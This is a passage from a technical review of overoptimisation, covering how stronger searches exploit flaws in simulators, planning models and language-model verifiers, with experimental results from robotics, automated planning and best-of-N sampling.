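Fixing the simulator sometimes solved the problem. After Sims removed the bugs, his creatures evolved many realistic ways of moving. William Punch and a group of physicists had less success when they searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed their model to forbid this, but the next result broke another law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

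Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 that researchers sent in after a call for surprising results. The collection shows that such exploits occur in many kinds of simulator, but not how often, because nobody counted the searches that ended in ordinary solutions.

### One robot's controllers, mapped in simulation and reality

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, compared simulation and reality for a four-legged robot simple enough to test almost exhaustively. Two numbers determined how its eight motors moved, and its score was the distance it covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs of evolution in simulation, the best controllers averaged 1,294 mm in the simulator but only 411 mm on the real robot. The standard deviation across runs was 55 mm in simulation and 425 mm in reality.

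To find out why, the researchers carried out 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the robot, covering the whole range of both numbers. The simulated map had four main peaks, but the real map seemed to have only one, which partly overlapped a simulated peak. Gaits in one corner of the map scored highly in simulation and very badly in reality. The simulator modelled slipping feet poorly, and small errors have large effects on gaits in which the robot is often off balance.

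However, many controllers covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and in reality, about as far as hand-tuned gaits. The search could have found these true solutions, but it often selected controllers that the simulator overrated. A weaker search would not necessarily have done better, because both maps had a large region of poor controllers, and a randomly chosen controller might well have covered less than 411 mm.

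Mouret and colleagues concluded that a high simulated score and an accurate simulation are partly conflicting goals, and they had evolution pursue both. Every 20 generations, they picked the candidate that differed most from the others and tested it on the real robot. They trained a program on these few tests to predict how closely simulation and reality would match for any other candidate. They argue that predicting where a simulator is wrong can be much easier than correcting it. For example, simulated robots sometimes leap unrealistically high when they hit the ground, and a simple height limit is enough to identify these cases.

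With only about ten tests on the robot, this method found controllers that made it walk about as far in reality as in simulation. The real robot walked further with them than with controllers from any other method in the comparison, including a search that ran entirely on the robot with 20 tests. But the distances fell short of the best possible in either setting, about 1,500 mm. The search probably missed some of the best real gaits because it avoided behaviour that the simulator could not predict.

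That search evaluated about 8,000 candidates in simulation and about ten on the robot. Wan and colleagues found a similar trade-off across the robot verifiers in their survey. The fewer resources a verifier needs for each judgement and the more often it gives one, the less a high score indicates about the task. Strong searches need thousands of evaluations, so they tend to use the less trustworthy evaluators, which are the only ones practical to run that many times.

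### A learned simulator that had never seen a fall

Some newer simulators are neural networks that learn from recordings to predict a robot's next state. They can simulate long movements by taking their own predictions as input. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined one of these, the Robotic World Model, which simulates a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. Singh rebuilt the network, trained it on the 200 seconds of walking data that its developers had released, and used reinforcement learning to train walking controllers inside it. Singh also built a separate physics simulator by hand to stand in for the real robot in the tests.

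In a pilot, controllers trained in three rebuilt networks fell in every test episode, while a controller trained in the developers' released network fell in 10 per cent. Yet average rewards were higher inside the rebuilt networks (3.8 to 5.1) than inside the released one (2.1).

The robot never falls in the 200 seconds of data, so the rebuilt networks had no examples of a fall to learn from. Controllers trained in these networks fell in at most 0.2 per cent of 512 simulated episodes, but in all 80 episodes of the physics test. Reinforcement learning had also moved these controllers far from the training data. Their simulated states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from it as those of the developers' own controller, compared with 1.9 times for the controller trained in the released network.

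The missing falls can't be the whole explanation. Singh tested whether the released network could predict falls just before they happened. It predicted none of the eight, yet it still produced controllers that walked.

To guard against unfamiliar states, the developers' design has five predictors estimate the next state and reduces the controller's reward when they disagree. This defence failed in a different way with a network that Singh trained on 6 million steps from the physics simulator. The penalty for disagreement exceeded the reward for walking, so the controller learned to end each simulated episode as soon as possible, and episodes shrank from 228 steps to one. Singh traces part of the failure to two mistakes in the training setup, so this result is weak evidence of how well such penalties work in general.

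Singh also found that more accurate predictions did not ensure better walking. In the largest experiment, Singh fine-tuned the released network on data from the physics simulator and tested 18 of the resulting copies. All 18 predicted the robot's state one and eight steps ahead more accurately than the original did, but 13 produced mostly failed controllers. Twenty small updates to the network were enough to cause this. Only two copies were more accurate 100 steps ahead, the length of the simulated movements used in training, so worse long-range predictions may partly explain the failures. But the 100-step error was also a poor guide to which copies would produce walking controllers.

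One likely reason is that Singh measured accuracy along recorded walks, whereas reinforcement learning tries movements that aren't in the recordings. Running the developers' controller inside each network gave a much better ranking. However, this test may only detect how much fine-tuning had changed the original, and it requires a controller that already works.

The audit covers one robot with one trotting gait on flat ground. The recordings came from one simulator and the tests ran in another, with no hardware. Even the better controllers in the first full study fell in 31 to 45 per cent of episodes. Most controllers had the same amount of training, so the results don't show whether stopping earlier would have produced better ones.

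### Choosing among more movements

A more direct test varies only the strength of the search. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on a robot arm. They controlled the arm with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each decision, the model proposed N short movements. A simulator predicted the next five control steps of each movement and scored it for safety and progress, with equal weight. The arm then carried out the highest-scoring movement.

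The arm was also simulated, so the researchers could compare flawed simulators with one that matched the arm's world exactly. One flawed simulator added random errors to the predicted positions of objects, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. In the other two, the arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The 60 tasks included putting an apple on a plate and handing over a drinks can. Safety rules covered how to grasp objects and what the arm must not touch.

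| Candidates and simulator | Tasks completed safely | Episodes that broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75, position errors | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| 75, arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| 75, arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| 75, all three flawed simulators | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| 75, exact simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Search with flawed simulators produced about half the gain in safe completion that it produced with the exact simulator, but only about a fifth of the reduction in rule-breaking. Chance could explain a difference of about two percentage points between settings, so the overall gain of 3.2 points is modest evidence that search helped, and there is no sign that it did harm overall.

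The position errors removed most of the benefit. The score for approaching an object reaches its maximum when the gripper moves 8 cm closer, so a 10 cm error can make a useless movement look excellent. When the simulated arm is too strong or too weak, the error affects all the candidates in a similar way and so changes their ranking less, just as an error shared by all the available moves does little harm in a game.

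Performance on some tasks got much worse with more candidates. With position errors, safe completion of the drinks-can task fell from 50 per cent with five candidates to 10 per cent with 75. When the simulated arm was too weak, the share of episodes that broke a safety rule while placing a banana rose from 40 per cent with five candidates to 80 per cent with 50. In a task with a frying pan, moving from five candidates to 75 raised the chosen movements' average score in the flawed simulator from 0.12 to 0.20, but their score in the exact simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The arm almost never completed this task with the flawed simulator, although its completion rate reached 100 per cent with the exact one.

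Khattar and colleagues chose these tasks after seeing the results, and each single-task figure comes from ten episodes. If the true success rate on a task stayed at 30 per cent, a drop from at least five successes in one set of ten to at most one in another would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. With 60 tasks and three kinds of error, a few such drops could be luck. The evidence for a decline is stronger in a group of five difficult tasks involving a person. When the simulated arm was too strong, safe completion in this group fell from 82 per cent with 30 candidates to 70 per cent with 75. With 18 repetitions of each task instead of ten, it still fell, from 77 to 64 per cent, while safe completion with the exact simulator stayed above 80 per cent.

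### More missed dangers and more completed tasks

An unsafe movement can be chosen even when the simulator predicts the danger, if its progress score outweighs the penalty. Khattar and colleagues were more interested in missed unsafe choices, in which the simulator wrongly predicts no danger. To count these under position errors, they applied a stricter rule to saved decisions from 400 episodes. The rule discards every movement that the simulator predicts is unsafe and picks the one with the most progress from the rest. It resulted in 95 missed unsafe choices when applied to five candidates per decision, and 161 when applied to all 75.

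A larger set of candidate movements will include more dangerous ones that the simulator wrongly predicts are safe. The rule picks one of these if the simulator also predicts that it will make the most progress. A filter that relies on the simulator's predictions cannot remove these movements.

Safe completion could still rise slightly because unsafe choices that the simulator missed, though more frequent, remained rare, at roughly one decision in a hundred. The other decisions also had more candidates to choose from, and many of the extra candidates were safe and useful. A larger set also makes it more likely that a safe movement will outscore one that the simulator predicts is dangerous. The search therefore found both more flaws and more solutions, and the balance between them differed by task.

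The figure of 161 may also overstate the effect. With five candidates, the rule found no movement that looked safe in 268 decisions, and the researchers left those decisions out. With 75 candidates, it always found one, so none were left out. The 268 decisions probably involved dangerous situations, so including them may account for some of the extra missed choices. But among movements that the arm actually made, missed unsafe choices also increased when the simulated arm responded wrongly, from 17 to 50 when it was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong.

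Khattar and colleagues also tested soft selection, which picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to exp(β × score / σ), where σ is the typical spread of the scores and β controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. At β = 0 all candidates are equally likely, and as β grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. The table shows the best results they reported with 75 candidates.

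| Flaw in the simulator | Best β reported | Safe completion, best-of-N → soft | Rule-breaking, best-of-N → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak | 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Position errors | 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

Each of these gains is the best of four settings, so the optimizer's curse probably makes them look somewhat larger than they are. Two of the results exceed the 49.8 per cent that best-of-N achieved with the exact simulator. This could be chance, or it could be because even the exact simulator predicts only five control steps ahead, so the movement with the highest score isn't always the best way to begin a task.

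Changing the weights on safety and progress was less reliable. It raised safe completion to 86 per cent in tasks involving a person. But when the simulated arm was too weak, changing the weights lowered safe completion across 57 tasks to 48.8 per cent, from 54.2 per cent for soft selection with the original weights.

### Why many walking controllers transfer

Reinforcement learning in simulation has nevertheless produced some of the best controllers for real robots. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reviews controllers trained in simulation that then worked on real robots. Some guide four-legged robots over difficult terrain, some control two-legged robots, and some have flown drones faster than human champions. The review links much of this progress to simulators that run thousands of robots at once, which made the search far stronger. If stronger search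 usually found a simulator's flaws before true solutions, these controllers should have performed worse on real robots as training grew.

Aljalbout and colleagues argue that a simulator doesn't have to be exact, because a robust controller can tolerate differences between simulation and reality. One way to train such a controller is domain randomisation, which varies properties such as friction and mass from one simulated robot to the next, so a controller that depends on one precise value does badly on most of them. In 1997, Nick Jakobi had similarly proposed hiding the badly modelled parts of a simulation in an "envelope of noise". Mouret and colleagues objected that he gave no general method for choosing what to vary or by how much.

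*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains mathematically why this variation helps. Suppose a search trains on n simulators drawn at random from a range of possible ones and keeps the controller with the highest average score. The simulation optimization bias is

E[max over controllers of the average score on n simulators] − max over controllers of E[score on a random simulator].

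The first term is the winner's average performance in training. The second is the best that any controller could do across the whole range. The bias is a form of the optimizer's curse in which the error comes from the choice of simulators.

Adding simulators never increases this bias. With three simulators, a controller's average score equals the mean of its average scores on the three pairs. A search that could choose a different controller for each pair would score at least as high as one that must use a single controller for all three. The winner's score therefore can't be higher on average with three simulators than with two, and the same argument works for any larger number.

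Suppose floors are equally likely to be rough or slippery. One fast gait scores 10 on rough floors and 0 on slippery ones, another does the reverse, and a cautious gait scores 6.5 on both.

| Simulators used in training | Winner's average score in training | Bias | Winner's average score on a new floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 0.3 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 6.5 | under 0.01 | 6.5 |

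With one simulator, the search always chooses a fast gait that fails on half of all floors, but with 100 it almost always chooses the cautious one. Adding simulators steadily reduces the bias, but it doesn't always improve the chosen gait's performance on a new floor. With three simulators, that performance returns to 5.0 because one type of floor is always in the majority and the search chooses the gait suited to it.

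The 2019 paper estimates this bias during training to decide when to stop. Controllers trained only in randomised simulators then worked on two real systems. This result links success to randomisation more closely than the general record of walking robots does, because those robots also benefited from better physics engines, simulators fitted to measurements from real robots, and real data in training. A review of successful transfers, like a collection of amusing failures, doesn't show how many attempts had the opposite outcome.

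Randomisation protects a search only from errors that differ between the simulators. If researchers had varied the friction in Sims's simulator but left the collision bug in place, his creatures could still have thrown themselves into the air on every surface. They would have performed as well in a new simulator as in the ones used for training, so the simulation optimization bias would have been close to zero even though the creatures could not have jumped in the real world. Walking robots may be a favourable case because engineers know that friction, mass and motor strength are uncertain and can vary them. More variants or a longer search will not reveal a mistake that all the simulators share, but a few tests on the real robot might.

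## Does planning further ahead in a wrong model do harm? Evidence from automated planning

Errors in a robot simulator are mostly matters of degree, such as too little friction or too strong a motor. An automated planner's domain model is a list of rules that people usually write by hand, and leaving out one line can make an impossible plan count as valid.

The model describes the world as a set of facts, such as "the truck is at A". Each action requires certain facts, called its preconditions, and adds or deletes others. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, give the standard definition. An action taken in state s leads to the state

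(s \ deleted facts) ∪ added facts,

which means s without the deleted facts and with the added ones.

### One missing deletion

Suppose a truck at A must fetch a parcel from B. The model has three actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from X to Y | Truck at X | Truck at Y | Truck at X |
| Load at X | Truck at X, parcel at X | Parcel in truck | Parcel at X |
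| Unload at X | Truck at X, parcel in truck | Parcel at X | Parcel in truck |

The shortest plan is to drive to B, load, drive back and unload. Suppose the model omits the rule that driving deletes the truck's old location. After the first drive, the model lists the truck at both A and B. The planner can then load the parcel at B and unload it at A without driving back. This three-step plan is valid in the model, but in reality the truck is still at B.

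The four-step plan also passes, so the result depends on the planner. A planner that guarantees the shortest plan must return the false one, because no other plan of three steps or fewer passes.

A weaker planner that picks at random among the actions the flawed model allows, and stops when it reaches the goal, produces a plan that works in reality about once in 36 runs. Many planners save time by discarding any action that leads back to a state they have already reached. These planners never find a working plan, because they discard the necessary drive back to A. The flawed model already lists the truck at A, so the drive changes nothing in the model.

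A stronger planner doesn't always do worse. If a flaw allowed only a false plan of six steps, a planner that guarantees the shortest plan would return the true four-step plan, while a planner that accepts any plan might return either. As with best-of-N, the result of a strong search depends on whether the false candidate outscores the true one.

Errors can also make a model too strict. If the model wrongly requires a forklift for loading and there is none at B, the planner will report that nobody can deliver the parcel. The user loses a true solution, but no search can exploit this error, because a plan that uses a forbidden action never passes. When preconditions and goals only require facts to be true, each kind of error either only adds plans that pass or only removes them.

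| Part of the rule | Lets false plans pass | Blocks true plans |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Missing | Wrongly included |
| Added fact | Wrongly included | Missing |
| Deleted fact | Missing | Wrongly included |

### Repairing a model with plans that should fail

Testing a model on plans known to work will not reveal the missing deletion, because the true plan for the truck also works in the flawed model. Finding the error takes a counter-example, which is a plan that should fail, together with the step at which it should fail. Here, the counter-example is drive, load, unload, which should fail at the third step.

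Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher describe a repair method that Lin, Grastien and colleagues published in 2023 and later extended to counter-examples. The method runs all the test plans, including those that should fail, and lists the edits to the model that could correct each wrong result. It then applies the smallest set of edits that covers every wrong result, and repeats the process until all the tests give the right result.

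Both kinds of test are necessary. With only the counter-example, the method could require a parcel to be at its destination already before it can be unloaded. This single edit would block the false plan, but it would also block every delivery. Adding the true plan as a test rules out this edit.

This method is a search with an imperfect evaluator, since several models can pass the same tests. To measure how often it finds the right one, Lin and colleagues took models from planning competitions and added or removed preconditions and effects at random. The repaired models passed every test, but on average the method reversed only 41 per cent of the errors they had introduced. It selects the smallest repair, which isn't always the right one, and chooses arbitrarily between repairs of equal size.

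The method also ignores the names of actions and facts, although a name like "drive" suggests what the rule should be. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher tested whether language models could use such names on 12 of the damaged models. The table gives averages for the original method and the two best results.

| Repairer | Edits that were right | Planted errors reversed | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
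| Smallest repair that passes all tests | 69% | 41% | 100% |
| GLM 5.2, without seeing the tests | 93% | 83% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the tests | 85% | 83% | 92% |

The method with the perfect test score produced the repairs furthest from the original models. The language models' repairs were much closer, but each language model passed only 6 per cent of the tests in one domain, so their repairs also need checking. The original models are public, so the language models may have memorized some of them during training.

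In *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, Hwang and Won (2026) studied what happens when a controller acts on an uncertain repair. They simulated 24 two-stage devices, where a hidden rule determined which settings each stage accepted. The language model GPT-6 Astra proposed a rule for each of the 48 stages after seeing six observations of it. All 48 proposals fitted the observations, but only 16 were right.

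A controller that relied entirely on these proposals used 9,227 units over 1,536 tasks. Another gave the proposal half the weight and split the rest equally among all the rules that fitted. It used 9,030 units, about 2 per cent less, although it did worse on nine of the 24 devices and better on only eight.

The result changed when the controllers did the tasks in sequence and learned from each attempt. Treating all the rules that fit as equally likely then led to a cost of 7,960, compared with 8,500 for giving half the confidence to the proposal. The controller that favoured the proposal predicted failure more often, so it used a guaranteed backup on 741 tasks, compared with 571 for the other controller. It therefore observed fewer results and discovered only 16 of the 32 wrong proposals, while the other controller discovered 30. An error that makes a planner avoid an action can last a long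 time because the planner never observes the action succeed, whereas an error that makes an impossible action look possible is exposed on the first attempt.

Neither study compared stronger and weaker planners on the same flawed model, so neither shows how often a stronger planner exploits errors that a weaker one misses. Experiments on models learned from data come closer to measuring this, because they vary how far ahead the planner looks.

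### How far to look in a model learned from data

A planner can learn a model by recording what follows each action and treating the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. With few recordings, these frequencies will be inaccurate. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues tested how far ahead a planner should look in such a model.

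Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions. In each state, an action earned a random reward and led to one of five states with random probabilities. The aim was to maximise total reward, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γ^k, where γ is the discount factor. The planning horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so a γ of 0.5 gives two steps and a γ of 0.99 gives 100. They always judged the plans with γ at 0.99, but let the planner use lower values.

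The planner learned its model from 5 to 50 recordings of ten random actions each, which gave it an average of 2.5 to 25 observations of each action in each state. As the horizon grew from a single step, the loss (how much worse the plan was than the best possible one) first fell and then rose. The best γ increased with more data, but its average stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65. Planners with these models therefore did best by looking only two or three steps ahead, even though their plans were judged over a horizon of 100 steps.

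Jiang and colleagues also found that as the planning horizon grew, the plans' value in the learned model kept rising, while their true value rose and then fell. This is overoptimisation, with the planning horizon as the measure of search strength. They found a similar pattern in tree search with an exact simulator, where the best depth increased with the number of simulated sequences.

A planner can estimate the best horizon without knowing the true model. Jiang and colleagues split the recordings into three parts, planned with a model learned from two of them, and scored the plan in a model learned from the third. Choosing the horizon with the best average score in these checks gave results close to those of the best fixed horizon for each amount of data.

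### Short-sightedness against model error

Jiang and colleagues proved a limit on the loss that helps to explain the U shape. Write h for the planner's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and H for the horizon used to judge the plan. In these terms, their bound is

loss ≤ R × [(H − h) + 2h² × √(L / 2n)].

R is the largest reward for one step, and n is the number of times each action was observed in each state. L is the logarithm of 2 × states × actions × P / δ, where P is the number of policies (rules specifying which action to take in each state) that could be optimal at horizon h for some set of transition probabilities. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

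The first term, H − h, is the loss from ignoring distant rewards. It shrinks as the planner looks further ahead and reaches zero when h equals H. The second term is the loss from relying on the model. It grows with the square of the horizon because the planner can meet a wrong probability at each of the h steps, and each one can distort the total reward of up to h later steps.

The second term also grows with P, for much the same reason as in the optimizer's curse. With a horizon of one step, only one policy can be optimal, the one that takes the highest immediate reward in every state. In a problem with ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be optimal if the horizon is long enough.

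More data shrinks only the second term, so the best horizon gets longer. If L is treated as constant, the bound is lowest at h = ¼√(2n / L), so four times as much data doubles that horizon.

The bound is far too pessimistic to use for choosing a horizon. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) calculated in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that, for these random problems, following the bound would mean using the full horizon only with more than about 900,000 observations. With the 2.5 to 25 observations in the experiment, it would mean considering only the immediate reward, although looking two or three steps ahead worked better.

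How much a planner loses by using a short horizon also depends on the problem. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) derive a bound that accounts for how much the choice of action affects which state comes next. If the choice has almost no effect, a planner loses little by considering only immediate rewards. They give the example of a recommendation system in which today's suggestion doesn't change how people respond to later ones. Their analysis suggests that short horizons may be especially useful when the planner can't observe the full state.

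The best horizon may also differ between parts of the same model. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a maze whose model was exact in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. Their program used the model to improve its estimates of how much reward would follow from each position. With a fixed horizon, errors from the fourth room made learning fail. A version that learned where the model was wrong and looked less far ahead there did better than both the fixed-horizon version and a program that used no model.

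### Planner overfitting

Arumugam and colleagues call it "planner overfitting" when a planner optimises its behaviour to exploit errors in its model. They argue that anything that widens the range of policies the planner considers can cause this, and a longer horizon is only one way to widen it. A wider range is more likely to include a good policy, but also more likely to include one whose value the model badly overestimates.

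They tested two other ways of limiting the range. One was to plan as if a fixed share of actions would be random, which makes it harder for a policy to depend on a precise error in the model. On the same kind of random problems, a moderate share worked best, and the best share fell as the data grew.

The other was to limit the size of the neural network that chose the actions. Arumugam and colleagues tested this only in Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a spacecraft must land gently in a target area. They recorded 40,000 episodes, trained a model on them and used reinforcement learning inside the model to train policies with between 1 and 2,000 hidden units. Larger policies scored higher in the model, but scores in the real game fell once policies had more than about 250 units. Poor training can't explain this decline, because the larger policies did better in the model they had trained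 in.

### A horizon sweep on control tasks

Planners for control tasks usually replan after every action, which limits the harm from errors in distant predictions. *HaM-World* (2026) tests such a planner on simulated bodies and mechanisms. At each step, the planner tries out many action sequences in a learned model and scores them by predicted reward. It carries out only the first action of the chosen plan, then plans again from the new observation.

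The planner normally looked six steps ahead. The researchers changed this horizon after training and left everything else the same.

| Task | Score at 6 steps | Best score (horizon) | Score at 20 steps | Change from 6 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (swing up a pole) | 58.9 | 63.6 (12) | 61.7 | +5% |
| Cheetah (run) | 184.4 | 196.2 (14) | 168.1 | −9% |
| Reacher (reach a target) | 150.6 | 150.6 (6) | 126.0 | −16% |
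| Finger (spin an object) | 254.0 | 254.0 (6) | 36.0 | −86% |

Looking 20 steps ahead lowered scores on three of the four tasks and made each decision take at least three times as long. Prediction errors grew quickly as the model predicted further ahead. In the Finger task, the error was about eight times as large at 20 steps as at five. Reacher and Finger had the largest errors at 20 steps and the largest drops in score.

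Model errors may not fully explain the fall in scores. A 20-step plan has more than three times as many actions to choose as a six-step plan, but the planner tried the same number of candidates for each, so it may have searched the longer plans less thoroughly. To separate the two causes, the researchers would need to repeat the sweep with an exact model. The model was also trained on data collected by the six-step planner, so longer plans may have led to states that were less common in that data.

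At its usual horizon, the planner benefited from the model despite the model's errors. In each of 600 test situations, the model scored 64 candidate sequences, and the one it scored highest was actually the best in 33 per cent of situations. A random choice would have been the best in less than 2 per cent.

### How much lookahead helps in practice

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) note that earlier studies of long plans had conflicting results. In some, errors accumulated and performance fell, while in others performance kept improving with search depth. They studied the question with MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of its environment and plans in it with Monte Carlo tree search. Their eight tasks included Atari games, control tasks, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board.

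Planning mattered most during learning. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the full program scores 100, a version that looked only one step ahead had a median score of 47. Using deeper search only to work out what the program should learn raised the median to 69, and using it only to choose actions during training raised it to 67. But deep search was often unnecessary. Planning two steps ahead worked surprisingly well even in Go, and more complex planning helped mainly on the hardest reasoning tasks.

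These results suggest that a longer horizon often adds little, but they don't show that it does harm. The difference from Jiang and colleagues' results may come partly from the data. The model in Jiang and colleagues' planner, like the learned simulator in the ANYmal D audit, came from a fixed set of recordings, so it was never corrected when a plan relied on one of its errors. MuZero and the Atari agents that trained with search acted on their plans during training and learned from the results.

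## Do wrong answers overtake right ones as language models sample more?

AlphaZero and MuZero acted on what their searches found, so when an evaluation was wrong, training on the bad result could correct it. Searches with language models usually lack this correction. A program samples many answers from the model, scores them with a separate verifier and submits one. Neither the model nor the verifier is then trained on the outcome, so a verifier that overrates a certain kind of wrong answer will keep overrating it however many answers are sampled.

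### An early peak at 400 samples

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI saw the effect in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They collected 8,500 school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They trained a version of GPT-3 to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each by whether its final number was right. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. On new problems, the system wrote many solutions and submitted the one the verifier rated most likely to be correct.

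When the verifier chose among 100 solutions per problem, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 175 billion that answered once. Accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues concluded that large searches risk finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". The model that wrote the solutions had no access to the verifier's scores, but with enough independent samples, some wrong solution happened to have the features that the verifier overrated.

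Small verifiers worked well even with much larger solution-writing models, which suggested that the verifiers often relied on rough signs of quality instead of checking the working. Taking a vote on the final answer among several of the top-scoring solutions also improved accuracy. With 100 solutions, it was best to include the top three to five in the vote, and with 3,200, about the top 30. A vote protects against one wrong solution with an unusually high score, as long as the other high-scoring solutions don't share its answer.

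### A formula for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured how this peak depends on the evaluator. In their experiment, smaller reward models imitated a large one whose score counted as the true value. They described the strength of best-of-N by a distance d, which measures how far the selected answers differ from what the model would normally write. For n samples,

d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n).

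The gain in true value over a single answer closely followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The gain is largest at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The decline is slow because d grows only with the square root of the logarithm of n. For a reward model that peaks at 100 samples, the formula gives these gains.

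| Samples | Distance d | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 86% |
| 100 | 1.9 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 2.9 | 74% |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 56% |

A user who draws ten times too many samples does better than one who draws ten times too few. The gain would not disappear until about five million samples.

As the reward models grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, β fell smoothly, so the peak came later and was higher. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which the search reaches answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. On this view, a larger reward model scores unfamiliar answers more accurately. Making the answering model larger barely changed the distance at which the peak came.

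More training data also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 human-style comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examined the effect of data with newer models, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and treating the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true values. A formula based on the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons fitted the results well for several model sizes and levels of noise. This square root grows by only about 40 per cent when the number of comparisons grows 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000.

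In these experiments, a larger reward model measured true value in place of people. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models tend to resemble one another. If both models overrate a bad answer, the experiment counts it as good, so true value might fall sooner with human judges.

### Programs that pass incomplete tests

Software tests usually return pass or fail instead of a score, so a search can stop at the first program that passes. Stroebl and colleagues studied this kind of search on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. Each task comes with a few tests, and other researchers later wrote far more thorough ones. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the thorough ones to decide which programs were correct. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from models ranging in strength up to GPT-4o.

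Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. The relationship was nearly linear across several model families. For many of the weaker models, even a program that passed was less likely to be right than GPT-4o's first attempt.

Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well, but some of the pattern would appear even if the tests accepted the same share of wrong programs from every model. Suppose they accept every right program and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, about 1 per cent of its passing programs will be wrong. If it is right 30 per cent of the time, 19 per cent will be. The results therefore don't show that wrong programs from weaker models are more likely to pass the tests.

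The wrong programs the researchers examined contained ordinary mistakes. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another sorted number words such as "three" and "one" but dropped any duplicates. Most of the difference between models came from tasks with poor tests, which made up nearly half of HumanEval.

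To find the best limit on attempts, Stroebl and colleagues gave each right program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed. They subtracted nothing for the attempts themselves. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four language models compared, because the tasks that remain after a few attempts are mostly hard. With a penalty of 10, the best limit appears to be zero attempts for almost all of them, according to the researchers' mathematical model.

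These limits depend heavily on the penalty for wrong programs. If wrong programs do no harm, more attempts can only help. For the Code Llama and Command models, the false share rose more slowly with extra attempts, so the best limit was much higher when the penalty was small. The researchers could not explain this difference.

The search stops at the first program that passes, so the experiment measures whether a right or a wrong program passes first on each task. The average over all tasks shows how the share of passing programs that are wrong rises with the number of attempts. It does not show overoptimisation, because the search never replaces a right program with a wrong one that scores higher.

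### Guided search and the solutions it throws away

A search can also use a verifier before an answer is finished. Yu and colleagues used one to keep the top eighth of partial solutions after each step. They compared the coverage of this guided search with that of repeated sampling, using two language models with 7 billion parameters each.

The experiments used two kinds of verifier. An outcome value model estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, and a process reward model estimates whether each step is correct. In every combination, guided search was ahead when each method produced one complete solution and behind when each produced 32.

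| Problems and verifier | Repeated sampling ahead by | Its lead at 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| School problems, process reward model | 16 solutions | about 5 points |
| Competition problems, outcome value model | 4 solutions | about 20 points |

Guided search still solved more problems as its budget grew, but repeated sampling improved faster.

Yu and colleagues trace the loss to two errors. One is misranking, in which the verifier scores wrong partial solutions above right ones. They generated up to 256 candidate first steps for each problem. With more candidates, more problems had at least one right first step among them, but the verifier's chance of keeping one barely improved, levelled off or even fell. The optimizer's curse may explain this, since every extra wrong candidate is another chance for the verifier to greatly overrate a wrong step.

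Misranking partial solutions does little harm unless the search discards every right one. To find out how often this happened, the researchers had the model finish each partial solution several times, and counted a partial solution as right if any attempt reached the correct answer. In 77 to 89 per cent of failed searches with the outcome value model, the search had found right partial solutions and discarded them all. In the rest, there was a step at which it found none. Discarding was most common when few candidates were right.

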